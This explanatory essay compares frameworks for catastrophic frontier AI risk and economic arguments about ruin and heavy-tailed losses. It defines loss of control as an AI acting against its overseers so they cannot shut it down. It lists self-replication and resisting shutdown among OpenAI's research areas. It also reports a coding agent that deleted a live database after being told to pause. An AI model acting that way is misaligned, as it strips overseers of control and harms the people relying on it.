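# Risk management for AI harms that are fast, severe and irreversible

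## What conventional IT risk management does and assumes

Conventional IT risk management is the cycle by which an organisation identifies, scores, reduces, monitors and repairs failures in its computer systems. Practitioners expect some failures to happen anyway, and they plan to notice them, fix the damage and learn from them. Some AI researchers and companies argue that this approach does not work for certain harms from the most capable AI systems, because those harms could be too large to absorb, too fast to interrupt or impossible to undo.

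The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) write much of the guidance on the ordinary cycle. NIST writes mainly for federal agencies, though companies and universities in many countries also use its documents. ISO's *Risk management* (2018), usually called ISO 31000, covers any kind of risk in any industry. It consists of guidelines, so organizations cannot be certified for following it. ISO confirmed the text in 2023, and an ISO committee is drafting a third edition.

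ISO defines risk very broadly, as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". The definition in NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (2012) is closer to everyday use and lends itself to calculation: risk typically depends on how much harm an event would do and how likely the event is.

### How the cycle runs

Conventional IT risk management starts with a list of risks. In NIST's *Identifying and Estimating Cybersecurity Risk for ERM* (2025), each entry has four parts: something of value, a threat to it, a weakness that lets the threat in, and the consequence. A hospital might list its patient records, a criminal gang, a server with out-of-date software, and a week of cancelled operations. Staff keep these entries in a table called the risk register and update it each time they repeat the process. NIST lets them leave out highly unlikely scenarios, such as a meteorite hitting the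 data centre, but warns them not to dismiss threats too early. Any scenario they leave out gets no later analysis. This is a sensible way to save effort on an office network, but it is less clearly sensible for an enormous harm that has never happened, because staff could easily dismiss that harm as highly unlikely.

Assessors then rate each entry's likelihood and impact, either in numbers or in words such as "low" and "high". NIST cautions that the results are often not precise measurements, because they depend on subjective data and the assessor's skill. The results also become outdated as systems and threats change. In the 1970s Robert Courtney, an engineer at IBM, proposed estimating how often each bad outcome would occur and what it would cost. Federal guidance issued in 1979 built on his method but recommended estimating only to the nearest order of magnitude, because hardly anyone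 had data on actual losses. According to NIST's history of the subject, many users entered exact-looking figures anyway and then trusted the results more than the inputs justified.

With the scores in hand, managers decide what to do about each risk. Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues (2025), in *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management*, the current NIST guide to handling incidents, list four choices:

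- accept the risk as it stands
- mitigate it, by removing weaknesses or adding safeguards
- transfer it, by sharing some of the consequences with another party such as an insurer
- avoid it, by getting rid of whatever is open to attack

Most of the daily work is mitigation, and patching is the most familiar kind. Someone finds a flaw in a program, the maker writes a correction (a patch), and everyone who runs the program installs it. Often an attacker finds the flaw first, and everyone else learns of it from the attacks on the first victims. Mitigation never removes all the risk, so a person with authority has to accept what remains. Under guidance that NIST issued in 2004, a senior official in each federal agency formally accepts the risk of operating a system. Nobody in this process aims for zero risk, and Nelson and colleagues describe another incident as "inevitable".

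So the organisation uses software to collect records from networks, machines and user accounts, and to filter them until there are few enough for people to read. Analysts decide whether something odd is an incident. If it is, responders contain it, which means they stop it spreading, for instance by moving an infected laptop to an isolated network. Security software can do some of this automatically. Responders then delete the malicious code, close the accounts that the intruder took over, and restore normal service. Nelson and colleagues list restoring from clean backups, rebuilding systems, patching and changing passwords as recovery steps, and say that the organisation may have to replace hardware if the intruder is very skilled.

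How quickly a service must be restored is a business decision. A recovery time objective is the longest an organisation is willing to let a service stay down, which might be one hour for card payments and three days for the staff newsletter. A recovery point objective is how much recent data it is willing to lose. For example, a firm that backs up every night has accepted losing up to a day's work.

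The last step is learning. Responders look for the root cause, hold a review meeting, and use what they find in the next round of planning. Nelson and colleagues also want organisations to compare the impact they estimated with the impact they suffered, which is how the scores improve over time. Very little of this is specific to computing. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) cites a review of practice across industries that found five steps in most of them: planning, identification, analysis, treatment, and control and monitoring.

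### Putting a price on a year of risk

Managers need some way to decide how much a safeguard is worth. The usual tool is expected annual loss, which the textbook *Invitation to Cybersecurity* presents as annualized loss expectancy:

expected annual loss = cost of one incident × expected number of incidents per year

In a ransomware attack, criminals scramble a firm's files and demand payment to unscramble them. If an attack would cost the firm $2 million and has a 10% chance of happening in any year, the expected annual loss is $2 million × 0.1 = $200,000.

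Now suppose that good backups would cut the cost of an attack to $500,000, because the firm could restore its files instead of rebuilding them. The expected annual loss falls to $50,000, a saving of $150,000 a year. Under this rule, the firm should buy the backups if they cost $60,000 a year, but accept the risk if they cost $160,000. The backups don't change the 10% chance of an attack, so all of the benefit comes from repairing the damage afterwards.

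Where does the 10% come from? The firm's own history is not much help. At a true rate of 10% a year, the chance of ten years without an attack is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%, so a quiet decade is weak evidence of anything. But a thousand similar firms would suffer about 100 attacks a year between them. If the attacks are independent of one another, the count will fall between roughly 80 and 120 in 19 years out of 20, and an insurer who sees all thousand firms can put the rate between about 8% and 12% after a single year. The formula works for one firm because many other firms have already had the accident. (It also treats a rare ruinous loss and a common small one as equal whenever their averages match, which is a separate problem.)

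### Four conditions

The example comes out so neatly because ransomware, for a firm like this one, satisfies four conditions that the guidance seldom spells out.

Conventional IT risk management assumes that losses are frequent enough to be counted. Without past incidents, assessors have no rate to put in the formula and nothing to check their guesses against. The learning step also depends on having failures to learn from.

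Conventional risk management also assumes that losses are small enough to survive, since a firm can learn from a terrible year only if it still exists afterwards. It assumes, too, that whoever accepts the risk bears most of the loss. *AI Risk Management Can Learn a Lot From Other Industries* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, argues that most risk management techniques were developed to protect one particular person or company, whereas a terrorist attack with an AI-designed bioweapon would harm society at large. This is a fair point about practice but a little hard on the official guidance, because NIST tells assessors to consider harm to other organisations and to the nation. Still, a company deciding whether to buy backups will normally include only its own costs in the formula.

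The third condition is that people have enough time between the first sign of trouble and the worst of the damage to detect the problem, decide what to do and do it. Nelson and colleagues mention that some organisations redirect an intruder into a sandbox, a sealed-off imitation of the real system, and watch for a while to gather evidence. They call the delay potentially dangerous and want lawyers to discuss it first. Organisations can consider this approach only because intrusions often unfold slowly enough for someone to watch them.

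Finally, the damage has to be repairable. Harm is irreversible when no feasible effort can undo it, and partly reversible when undoing it takes great expense or effort, or a long time. Restoring a database from last night's backup comes close to complete reversal.

An organisation can usually cope when one of these conditions fails on its own. A server can crash in a millisecond, too fast for anyone to step in, but this does little harm if it restarts. An unsaved document can't be recovered, but the loss is only an afternoon's work. It is harder to cope when several conditions fail together, because each normally compensates for the others. The claim about AI is most defensible when read as a claim about such combined failures, since speed or permanence alone would not be enough to show that the ordinary cycle is unsuitable.

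### Where IT already breaks its own rules

IT does not always meet the four conditions. After a data breach, a hospital can warn its patients and fix the vulnerability, but it can't recall the copies, and patients can't change a leaked diagnosis as they would a password. Owners of stolen cryptocurrency also seldom get their money back, because no bank can reverse a payment once the network has confirmed it. In both cases the cycle still does some good, but mostly for people who might be harmed later.

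Recovery has also become slower. When NIST published the previous edition of its incident guide in 2012, incidents were relatively rare and recovery usually took a day or two. Nelson and colleagues report that incidents are now frequent and far more damaging, and that recovery often takes weeks or months. The higher frequency makes the first condition easier to meet, but the slower recovery makes the fourth harder to meet.

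Industrial control systems are the computers that run physical machinery in power stations, factories and water works. One incident that Nelson and colleagues describe is an intruder stealing credentials and using them to make such systems shut down or destroy critical equipment. A backup can restore the control software, but not a destroyed turbine or the life of someone standing next to it. Engineers in these industries therefore already follow stricter rules. A chemical plant will typically have a safety system, separate from its everyday controls, that halts the process when the pressure passes a set limit, without waiting for an analyst to decide whether the reading counts as an incident. Operators are also wary of patching a running plant, because a botched update could cause an accident, so they tend to save such work for planned shutdowns.

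The worst AI harms therefore differ from ordinary IT harms in degree. A few industries already apply much of what people propose for AI to their most dangerous equipment. The AI Frontiers commentary argues that AI developers are reinventing methods that other fields already use. Financial firms deal with losses that mount in seconds, security teams with intelligent adversaries, and environmental regulators with harm to outsiders. The commentary concedes that no single field has had to face all of these at once, along with a technology that changes every few months. Borrowing techniques one at a time is good advice, but whether they add up to enough protection depends on the harms.

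### Frontier AI and three possible harms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the systems that people build on them. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) defines it more narrowly, following earlier work, as highly capable AI that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. The problem with the narrower definition is that it includes the danger, which the first definition leaves to be assessed for each model.

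Developers have their own formal tests for which harms count as severe. Three possible harms recur in the debate, and each makes the four conditions harder to meet in a different way.

The first is biological weapons. A model might help someone choose, obtain, produce or release a dangerous pathogen, which has usually required trained specialists. Anthrax doesn't normally spread from person to person, so an attack would largely be limited to people exposed to the release, but smallpox does, so an outbreak would continue even after police had arrested everyone responsible. Quarantine is the closest equivalent to disconnecting an infected laptop, but it is far slower and less reliable. Vaccines and drugs can prevent later deaths but can't reverse earlier ones. There are also too few similar cases to estimate a yearly rate.

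Large cyberattacks are the closest of the three to ordinary IT. An attacker uses AI to find flaws in widely used software and break into many organisations at once, such as hospitals, banks and electricity companies. Much of the damage would be repairable by the usual means, and the sceptic's case is strongest here. But organisations share some of those means. Nelson and colleagues note that many rely on outside contractors, cloud companies and internet providers when something goes wrong, and those firms can't help everyone in the same week. An attack on everyone at once would also invalidate the insurer's calculation, which assumed that the thousand firms would suffer losses independently.

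Loss of human control, the least familiar of these harms, means that an AI system, or many copies of one, acts against the intentions of the people responsible for it and they can no longer correct it or shut it down. The loss could be partial, if people regained control at great cost, or permanent. Campos and colleagues include potential human extinction among the risks from frontier AI that experts have warned about. There is no past case of permanent loss to assess, so estimates of its likelihood rest on argument and on experiments with present systems, and reasonable people disagree enormously about it. Loss of control would also undermine incident response, because every step from containment onwards assumes that responders can still control their own machines.

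## How frontier AI harms are classified

Companies and lawmakers need a rule for deciding which AI harms get controls beyond the ordinary risk management cycle. A rule that is too broad would delay fixes for ordinary software bugs by requiring reviews meant for severe risks, such as biosecurity reviews, while one that is too narrow may let a company treat a possible catastrophe as a routine risk.

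Several large developers have written special rules for some AI risks. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, published *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* in 2025. According to the paper, conventional risk management may not be adequate for some risks, and special rules are most valuable for risks with four features: the AI adds danger beyond that of existing tools, the harm could be severe and widespread, there is a credible path to it, and the effects could be instantaneous or irreversible. Developers and governments turn these features into criteria in different ways, and small differences in wording change which harms the criteria cover.

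### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains one of the most explicit versions. Under the revision of April 2025, the company gives its closest attention to an area of model ability only if the risk meets all five of these criteria:

- Plausible: there is an identifiable chain of causes leading from frontier AI to a severe harm.
- Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests of the abilities that would make the harm possible.
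- Severe: the harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or do hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage.
- Net new: without frontier AI, and with tools like those available in 2021, nobody could bring about the same outcome at that scale, at that cost, or with people of that skill.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: once the outcome happens, people feel the severe harm immediately, or the harm is inevitable because no feasible measure would remedy it.

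Three areas met OpenAI's criteria in April 2025: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (AI speeding up AI research). For each, OpenAI defines High and Critical levels of ability that trigger stronger safeguards.

The second criterion differs from the others because it depends on what OpenAI can test. OpenAI left nuclear weapons off the main list, partly because so much of the relevant knowledge is classified that nobody outside government can study the problem fully. It put them on a second list, of areas that could also lead to severe harm but need more research first. That list also includes a model's ability to copy itself, gather resources and resist shutdown. It's reasonable for a company not to promise tests it can't run, but this means the main list partly reflects what OpenAI knows how to measure, and it would be a mistake to read it as a ranking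 of dangers.

The word "or" in the fifth criterion also does a lot of work. If a harm meets the first four criteria, there are four possibilities:

| | A feasible remedy exists | No feasible remedy exists |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden | Qualifies | Qualifies |
| Slow | Does not qualify | Qualifies |

A cyberattack that stops card payments across a continent for a week and costs $300 billion qualifies because it is sudden, even if the banks then restore their systems. A crop disease designed with AI might take ten years to do the same damage, but it qualifies if nobody can stop it. Suppose instead that AI design tools introduce the same subtle weakness into thousands of bridges over ten years, and engineers can find and strengthen them for $300 billion. This harm doesn't qualify, because it is neither sudden nor unstoppable.

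If OpenAI had written "and" instead of "or", only severe harms that are both sudden and irremediable would qualify. The Frontier Model Forum calls its fourth feature "velocity and irreversibility" but explains it with an "or". The looser "or" is defensible because OpenAI also requires every harm to be severe, so any harm that qualifies is severe and also either sudden or irremediable. The case against the ordinary risk management cycle is strongest when several of the cycle's conditions fail together, and each of these harms breaks at least two.

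The meaning of "irremediable" is less clear. OpenAI describes the harm as "inevitable", which suggests that once the outcome has begun, nobody can prevent the rest of the harm. On this reading, a slow mass poisoning that doctors could halt would fail the fifth criterion even if many people had already died. On a broader reading, "irremediable" means that people can't undo the harm. Every outcome with thousands of deaths would then meet the criterion, so it would screen out little except economic damage.

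These criteria may change. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching the highest levels in it. OpenAI was still applying the framework on September 1, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra was the first to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity.

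### Meta's earlier version

OpenAI credits Meta in a footnote to its criteria. Meta (2025) had published a framework two months earlier with four criteria: plausible, catastrophic, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. Meta used the "or" in the last criterion before OpenAI did, and the two companies explain that criterion in almost the same words.

OpenAI made two substantial changes. It added the separate criterion that a risk be measurable, although Meta already wanted scenarios that it could simulate. It also attached numbers to severity, where Meta had asked for "large scale, devastating, and potentially irreversible harmful effects". Because potential irreversibility is part of Meta's definition of a catastrophe, the week without card payments might fail Meta's test while passing OpenAI's. (How far "potentially" stretches is anyone's guess.)

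The later version of Meta's framework, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, keeps all four criteria and adds loss of control to the areas they cover. Meta now also acknowledges that some catastrophic harms may unfold gradually or be partly remediable. It calls these harms serious and handles them through other safety processes, so a harm that does not meet the criteria is not necessarily small.

### The EU's contributing characteristics

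The European Union's AI Act places duties on companies whose general-purpose models carry "systemic risk". Companies can sign the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, July 2025) to help demonstrate compliance. The code lists three essential characteristics of a systemic risk, all taken from the Act. The risk is specific to abilities at the level of the most advanced models, it has a significant impact on the EU market, and that impact can spread at scale along the value chain, meaning the firms that build on, sell and use the model.

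They then list six contributing characteristics:

- the risk grows with the model's capabilities
- it grows with the model's reach
- it can materialise quickly, perhaps faster than anyone can mitigate it
- it can trigger other systemic risks or chain reactions
- it is difficult or impossible to reverse
- a few people or events can cause disproportionate harm

Contributing characteristics are evidence that a risk is systemic. The company lists possible risks, analyses their characteristics and decides which are systemic. The Code has no scoring system and no minimum number of contributing characteristics, so a slow and repairable harm can be systemic if it has the three essential ones. A fast and permanent harm is not systemic if its impact on the EU market is insignificant. By contrast, OpenAI leaves a risk off its main list if the risk fails any one of its criteria.

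The EU's approach is better at catching harms that are bad in unusual ways, but it leaves more to the company's judgment, so two companies could examine the same risk in good faith and reach opposite conclusions. Samwald and colleagues limit that judgment by naming four risks that every signatory must treat as systemic, whatever its own analysis finds: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Speed and reversibility therefore matter mainly when a company classifies risks outside these four.

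The Code's concept of irreversibility is also broader than OpenAI's. It covers permanent changes as well as lasting ones that would take extraordinary effort, resources or time to repair.

### How many deaths make a catastrophe

OpenAI's threshold of thousands of casualties is far higher than the one in Californian law. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), usually called SB 53, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Legislators lowered the casualty threshold from 100 people in an earlier draft that California State Assembly staff analysed.

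Classification also depends on the kind of incident. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a law firm's summary, lists a model helping to make or release weapons of mass destruction, committing cyberattacks or serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, and escaping its developer's control. California's definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from publicly accessible information, lawful federal government activity, and harm to which the model did not materially contribute.

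In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it meets the Californian and European rules. The framework's definition of catastrophic risk gives as examples more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. It omits the serious injuries that the Californian law counts, but this may make no practical difference because the figures are only examples. OpenAI notes that the Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently, and it keeps both documents in force.

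Researchers sometimes set the line much higher. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, gives several million deaths as an example of a catastrophe. The main lines compare as follows, with the UK government's general risk register included because the Frontier Model Forum cites it as a precedent:

| Source | Harm to people | Economic harm |
|---|---|---|
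| California Legislature | More than 50 dead or seriously injured in one incident | More than $1 billion in one incident |
| OpenAI, governance framework | More than 50 dead in one incident | $1 billion in one incident |
| UK National Risk Register | More than 1,000 dead | Tens of billions of pounds |
| Frontier Model Forum | Severe harm to many people | Tens of billions of dollars |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Thousands dead or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars |
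| Chin | Several million dead | No figure |

If "thousands" means at least 2,000 and "hundreds of billions" means at least $200 billion, the Preparedness Framework's threshold is at least 40 times California's for harm to people and 200 times California's for economic damage. OpenAI's threshold is therefore relatively harder for a purely economic disaster to meet. The gap is easier to justify because the thresholds have different purposes. California's determines which risks a company has legal duties to assess and manage. OpenAI uses its own to decide which risks deserve its most intensive preparation, and says that other safeguards deal with smaller harms.

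California's "single incident" condition may matter more than its numerical thresholds. If a model helped a thousand gangs steal $2 million each, the total would be $2 billion, but each theft would fall far below the damage threshold. The Preparedness Framework's definition of severe harm does not require a single incident. Meta's later framework includes fraud of this kind among its catastrophic outcomes, on the theory that AI could scam huge numbers of victims at once.

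### Sorting harms by response and by cause

Each of these rules either includes or excludes a risk. In *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) instead try to match every risk to a suitable response. They led the work for the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, which published it in November 2026.

They rate each situation for urgency and for potential consequences. Urgency rises when harm is already frequent, when it spreads quickly, and when people have little time to intervene. Consequences depend on how far the harm reaches, how long it lasts and whether anyone can reverse it. Together these ratings lead to four responses:

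| | Fairly local consequences | Widespread consequences |
|---|---|---|
| More urgent | Contain the harm quickly | If also hard to reverse: assess before deployment and prepare to intervene afterwards |
| Less urgent | Manage routinely and review periodically | If building up gradually: monitor for the long term and adjust early |

The ratings are qualitative, with no numerical thresholds. A risk's rating can change as models improve, as companies connect them to more important systems, or as safeguards get better.

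The scheme handles ordinary harms sensibly, which the other rules mostly leave out. Its weakness is that "urgency" covers both how often a harm happens and how little time there would be to act. Daily fraud is urgent for the first reason. An engineered pandemic has never happened and is urgent only for the second, so an official who relied mostly on incident counts would misclassify it.

Qiao and colleagues also differ from OpenAI on slow harms that cannot be remedied. OpenAI's criterion uses "or", so these harms fall under special controls. In the four-way scheme, a widespread harm that builds up gradually gets long-term monitoring, which is adequate only if someone notices it while there is still time to fix it. The report's executive summary is stricter. It recommends testing before deployment wherever consequences may be widespread and hard to reverse, and does not mention urgency. The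 stricter version seems safer for these harms.

Other researchers classify catastrophic risks by how they come about. Chin uses seven dimensions:

- whether anyone intends the harm
- whether the AI causes it by succeeding or by failing
- whether it starts with humans, AI or both
- whether one agent or several are involved
- whether the chain of causes is simple or full of feedback loops
- whether the harm reaches outsiders
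- whether it is a direct effect or a knock-on effect

Speed, size and reversibility are not among the seven dimensions, though Chin treats sudden and gradual loss of control as separate risks and cites another scheme that includes reversibility and timeframe. The dimensions are meant for choosing countermeasures. For risks with a simple chain of causes, such as biological weapons, Chin recommends traditional risk management techniques. These can be useful because a bioweapon attack has identifiable steps, and analysts can look for ways to block each one. But a simple chain of causes doesn't make the harm any smaller or easier to repair. Chin also classes the harm from such weapons as confined to those directly involved, which doesn't fit an epidemic, because infection spreads to other people.

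### Four cases

The differences are easier to see with particular harms. The table gives the likely verdicts, and the reasons follow.

| Case | OpenAI's five criteria | Samwald and colleagues (EU Code) | California Legislature | Qiao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty coding assistant | Excluded | Probably excluded | Excluded | Routine management or quick containment |
| AI-aided pathogen release | Included | Always included | Included above 50 casualties | Assessment before deployment |
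| Published weights with dangerous abilities | Included through the harms they allow | A source of systemic risk | Included through the harms they allow | Assessment before deployment |
| Slow loss of public trust | Excluded | Included if it comes from manipulation, otherwise uncertain | Excluded | Long-term monitoring |

Qiao and colleagues describe how, in July 2025, an AI agent on an online coding platform deleted a company's live database although the user had told it to pause changes. The harm was sudden but far below every severity threshold. The platform followed the ordinary risk management cycle and added safeguards, such as separating test databases from live ones. Under all the tests, this kind of failure needs no special regime. That could change if millions of firms used the same assistant and it failed everywhere on the same day, because the EU's drafters consider how widely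 a harm spreads, and the losses might then exceed $1 billion.

The tests also agree about a large AI-aided pathogen release. It meets the second half of OpenAI's fifth criterion, because the company expects a highly lethal and transmissible new agent to cause millions of deaths, with few safeguards available to society. It isn't instantaneous in the everyday sense, since infected people take days to fall ill and an outbreak lasts for months. It can count as net new even though some states have made such weapons before, because OpenAI asks whether the same people could have done it without frontier AI. The tests disagree about a smaller attack. If someone used a model to make anthrax and killed 200 people, that would be a catastrophe under Californian law but would fall below OpenAI's definition of severe harm. OpenAI's safeguards against bioweapons would still apply, because they depend on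 what the model can do, and a model can't predict how many people an attacker will reach.

Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and whoever has a copy can run it. Any harm from publishing them comes later, when someone uses a copy, and by then the developer can't recall the copies. This fits the tests awkwardly, because they are about whether the harm is reversible, and here the irreversible step comes before the harm. OpenAI deals with this by treating the release of weights as a change that requires a new assessment. Samwald and colleagues list release strategy and how easily safeguards can be removed among the sources of systemic risk. Under the World Internet Conference scheme, the right response combines assessment before deployment with the ability to roll back or shut down afterwards. Rollback and shutdown are mostly unavailable for published weights, so the assessment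 has to be good enough on its own.

Publishing a model's weights can also weaken the "net new" test for other developers. Meta's first framework compared a model with "existing tools and resources". Once one developer had published weights that could help make a pathogen, a rival could argue that its own equally dangerous model added nothing new. OpenAI prevents this by comparing with a world without frontier AI, and Meta's later framework makes a similar change. The Frontier Model Forum warns of "risk creep" when companies measure themselves against a baseline that keeps rising. With a fixed baseline, however, a careful developer may hold back while less careful ones carry on.

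The tests give the most conflicting results for a slow loss of public trust, such as when convincing fakes become so common that people gradually stop believing accurate news, including official warnings. OpenAI's framework used to cover persuasion, with a top level for models that could get almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. The company removed the category in April 2025, explaining that many of the problems need society-wide solutions and that persuasion risks did not fit its criteria, including its definition of severe harm. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz rejected this reasoning, arguing that OpenAI is still responsible even if society also needs to act.

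He has a point, particularly since OpenAI could have moved persuasion to its research list, as it did with nuclear weapons. European rules have since led OpenAI to cover part of the subject again. Its governance framework treats harmful manipulation as a systemic risk, although the other document still leaves it out. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and prefers monitoring after release to testing before it.

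Even the EU's category may not cover the imagined loss of trust. The category concerns the strategic distortion of what people believe or do, but trust could also decline because millions of people use AI carelessly, with no campaign behind it. A company would then have to decide for itself whether the three essential characteristics are present. It could plausibly conclude that they are not, since older and cheaper models also make convincing fakes. California's law would not cover the case either, because there is no single incident. Deaths and monetary damage are also poor measures of lost trust, which might affect those figures only when people ignored a warning they would once have believed.

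## Why average losses are a poor guide to catastrophic harm

Most of these rules give a harm special treatment once it passes a certain number of deaths or dollars. It isn't obvious why they should, because expected annual loss already accounts for severity. A harm that is a thousand times worse counts a thousand times as much. On that reasoning, a catastrophe calls for a bigger budget but not a different method.

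Reasoning from average losses fails when a loss is so large that nobody can carry on afterwards, or when losses are so uneven that past incidents give a poor estimate of the average.

### Losses that end the game

Suppose a player stakes everything on each round of a bet. With probability 0.99 the stake grows by 5%, and with probability 0.01 the player loses all of it. The average result of a round is

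0.99 × 1.05 + 0.01 × 0 = 1.0395

which is a gain of almost 4%. Judged by the average, this is a wonderful bet, and the player should take it as often as possible. If 1,000 players start with $100 each and play 100 rounds, their average holding should rise to about $4,800. But the chance of surviving all 100 rounds is 0.99 to the hundredth power, or about 37%. Around 370 players end up with roughly $13,000 each, and the rest have nothing. After 500 rounds only about seven players are still in the game, although the average is higher than ever.

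Ruin is a loss after which the player can't continue. If every exposure carries the same chance p of ruin, independently of the others, the chance of ruin within n exposures is

1 − (1 − p)^n

because (1 − p)^n is the chance of surviving all of them. Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, use a risk of one in 10,000 as their example. A single exposure at that level looks negligible, but 10,000 of them bring the chance of ruin to 63%. Anyone who accepts the first exposure as reasonable has the same grounds for accepting the next, which is how the total builds up.

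Taleb and colleagues conclude that policymakers should treat any genuine risk of total ruin as if it were inevitable. This goes too far, because it assumes that the risk stays the same with each exposure. If the risk starts at 1% and halves each time, the cumulative risk never reaches 2%, however many exposures there are. Humanity could in principle take a dangerous step a few times and get better at it. But cumulative risk still matters, and a company that assesses each new model separately against the same "acceptable" level of risk never calculates it.

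### When a few events make up most of the total

Averages can also mislead when everyone survives. Statisticians call a quantity heavy-tailed, or fat-tailed, when a few extreme values can make up most of the total. Wealth is heavy-tailed, since one person can be richer than the poorest two billion people together. Body weight is thin-tailed. Nobody weighs as much as ten average adults, and extreme weights are so rare that they hardly affect the total.

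Suppose that incidents of some kind cost at least $1 million each, and that the chance of one costing more than x million dollars is

P(loss > x) = (1/x)^1.1

This is a Pareto distribution, the standard example of a heavy tail. Half of the incidents cost less than $1.9 million, but the average is $11 million because the worst 1% account for about two thirds of all damage. In a thin-tailed (exponential) distribution with the same average, the worst 1% would account for less than 6%.

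An assessor with good records of 50 past incidents has about a 60% chance of having none from the worst 1%. In that case, the assessor will estimate an average of around $3.8 million, roughly a third of the true figure, and see nothing wrong in the records. If the exponent were 1 instead of 1.1, there would be no finite average, and the estimate would tend to keep rising as more incidents were added.

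Taleb and colleagues attribute heavy tails to interdependence. Many small, independent shocks largely cancel out, but when each can set off others, one failure can spread through the whole system. Their example is the 2008 financial crash. Banks had been growing more dependent on each other for decades, while economic data from the 1980s onwards looked so calm that economists named the period "the great moderation". An AI model that thousands of organisations rely on could link their failures in a similar way. There have been too few AI disasters to measure the tail, so for now this is an argument from analogy.

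### Weitzman's dismal theorem

In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the economist Martin Weitzman examined what happens to cost-benefit analysis when people don't know how heavy the tail is. His main example was climate change, but he included "runaway computer systems" in a short list of other possible catastrophes.

His model has two periods, the present and a future about two centuries away. Consumption is 1 today and C in the future, once all damage is counted. People are averse to risk, which means that an extra unit of consumption is worth more to them the poorer they are. An extra unit in the future is worth C^(−η), where η measures the strength of the aversion. With η = 2, halving consumption makes an extra unit four times as valuable.

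Weitzman then calculates how much people would give up today for one guaranteed extra unit in the future. If y is the natural logarithm of C, f(y) is its probability density and β is the weight people give to the future, the answer is

E[M] = β ∫ e^(−ηy) f(y) dy

When y follows a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with a known spread, the expected value of e^(−ηy) is finite. In practice, people must estimate the spread, s, from n observations and a prior belief proportional to s^(−k), where a larger k means more initial confidence that the spread is small. Averaging over all possible spreads turns the normal distribution into Student's t distribution. The two look almost the same in the middle, but the t distribution's tails shrink much more slowly, in proportion to |y|^(−(n+k)). As consumption approaches zero, y falls towards minus infinity and e^(−ηy) grows exponentially. Exponential growth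 eventually outpaces any fixed power, so the integral is infinite. More data increase n, but the integral remains infinite for any finite n.

To get a finite answer, Weitzman puts a floor under consumption. The floor depends on λ, the rate at which a society would trade consumption against the risk of its own destruction. A higher λ means that people value survival more, and it implies a lower floor. The dismal theorem is that for any n and k,

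lim (λ → ∞) E[M | λ] = +∞

With any finite amount of evidence, the answer grows without limit as the assumed value of survival rises. The theorem assumes that people remain risk-averse at every level of consumption, that they must infer the spread from limited data, and that their prior beliefs don't rule out enormous spreads too quickly. It also assumes that nobody can confidently set a limit on the damage. Most everyday risks don't meet this last condition. A fire, for example, can't destroy more than the building and its surroundings.

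In one of Weitzman's examples, η = 2 and there is a 0.5% chance of a catastrophe that ends civilisation. If λ = 1,000, people would pay up to 83% of their consumption to remove the risk. The same equations give 33% if λ = 100, which is close to common estimates for a single human life, and 98% if λ = 10,000. Nobody knows which value is right for a whole civilisation, so an analyst can get almost any answer by choosing λ.

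### Nordhaus's reply

The climate economist William Nordhaus agreed that the choice of probability distribution matters, but *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (Nordhaus, 2009) argues that the theorem holds only under limited conditions, which exclude many uncertain situations. According to *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (Nordhaus, 2010), an extra unit of consumption must become infinitely valuable as consumption approaches zero, and the probability of near-zero consumption must fall more slowly than that value rises.

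He finds the infinite value absurd. Suppose deflecting an asteroid that might hit the Earth would cost $10 trillion. Weitzman's kind of utility function implies that people should pay even if the chance of a collision were 10^(−1,000,000). Societies accept tiny risks of disaster when removing them would be ruinously expensive.

For the other condition, Nordhaus uses a simpler model in which the probability density of very low consumption c is proportional to c^k. (This k is not the same as Weitzman's.) The expected value of an extra unit of consumption is finite if k + 1 is greater than η, so the theorem applies only if the tail is very heavy or people are very averse to risk. To see how heavy real tails are, he collected output figures for 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Output fell by more than half in 1.1% of country-years, but the fitted exponent for all large falls was about 4.2.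 He calculates that even with an exponent of 3, the theorem would apply only if η were at least 4, which is higher than economists normally observe.

The margin is smaller than it looks because Nordhaus fitted his exponents to the share of disasters beyond a given size, which gives an exponent one higher than k. The threshold for η is therefore the fitted exponent itself, with no 1 added. For falls of more than 70% he found an exponent of about 2.4, not far above the η of 2 in Weitzman's example. The historical record also includes only countries that collapsed while others could still trade with them and send aid, and no case of the whole world collapsing together.

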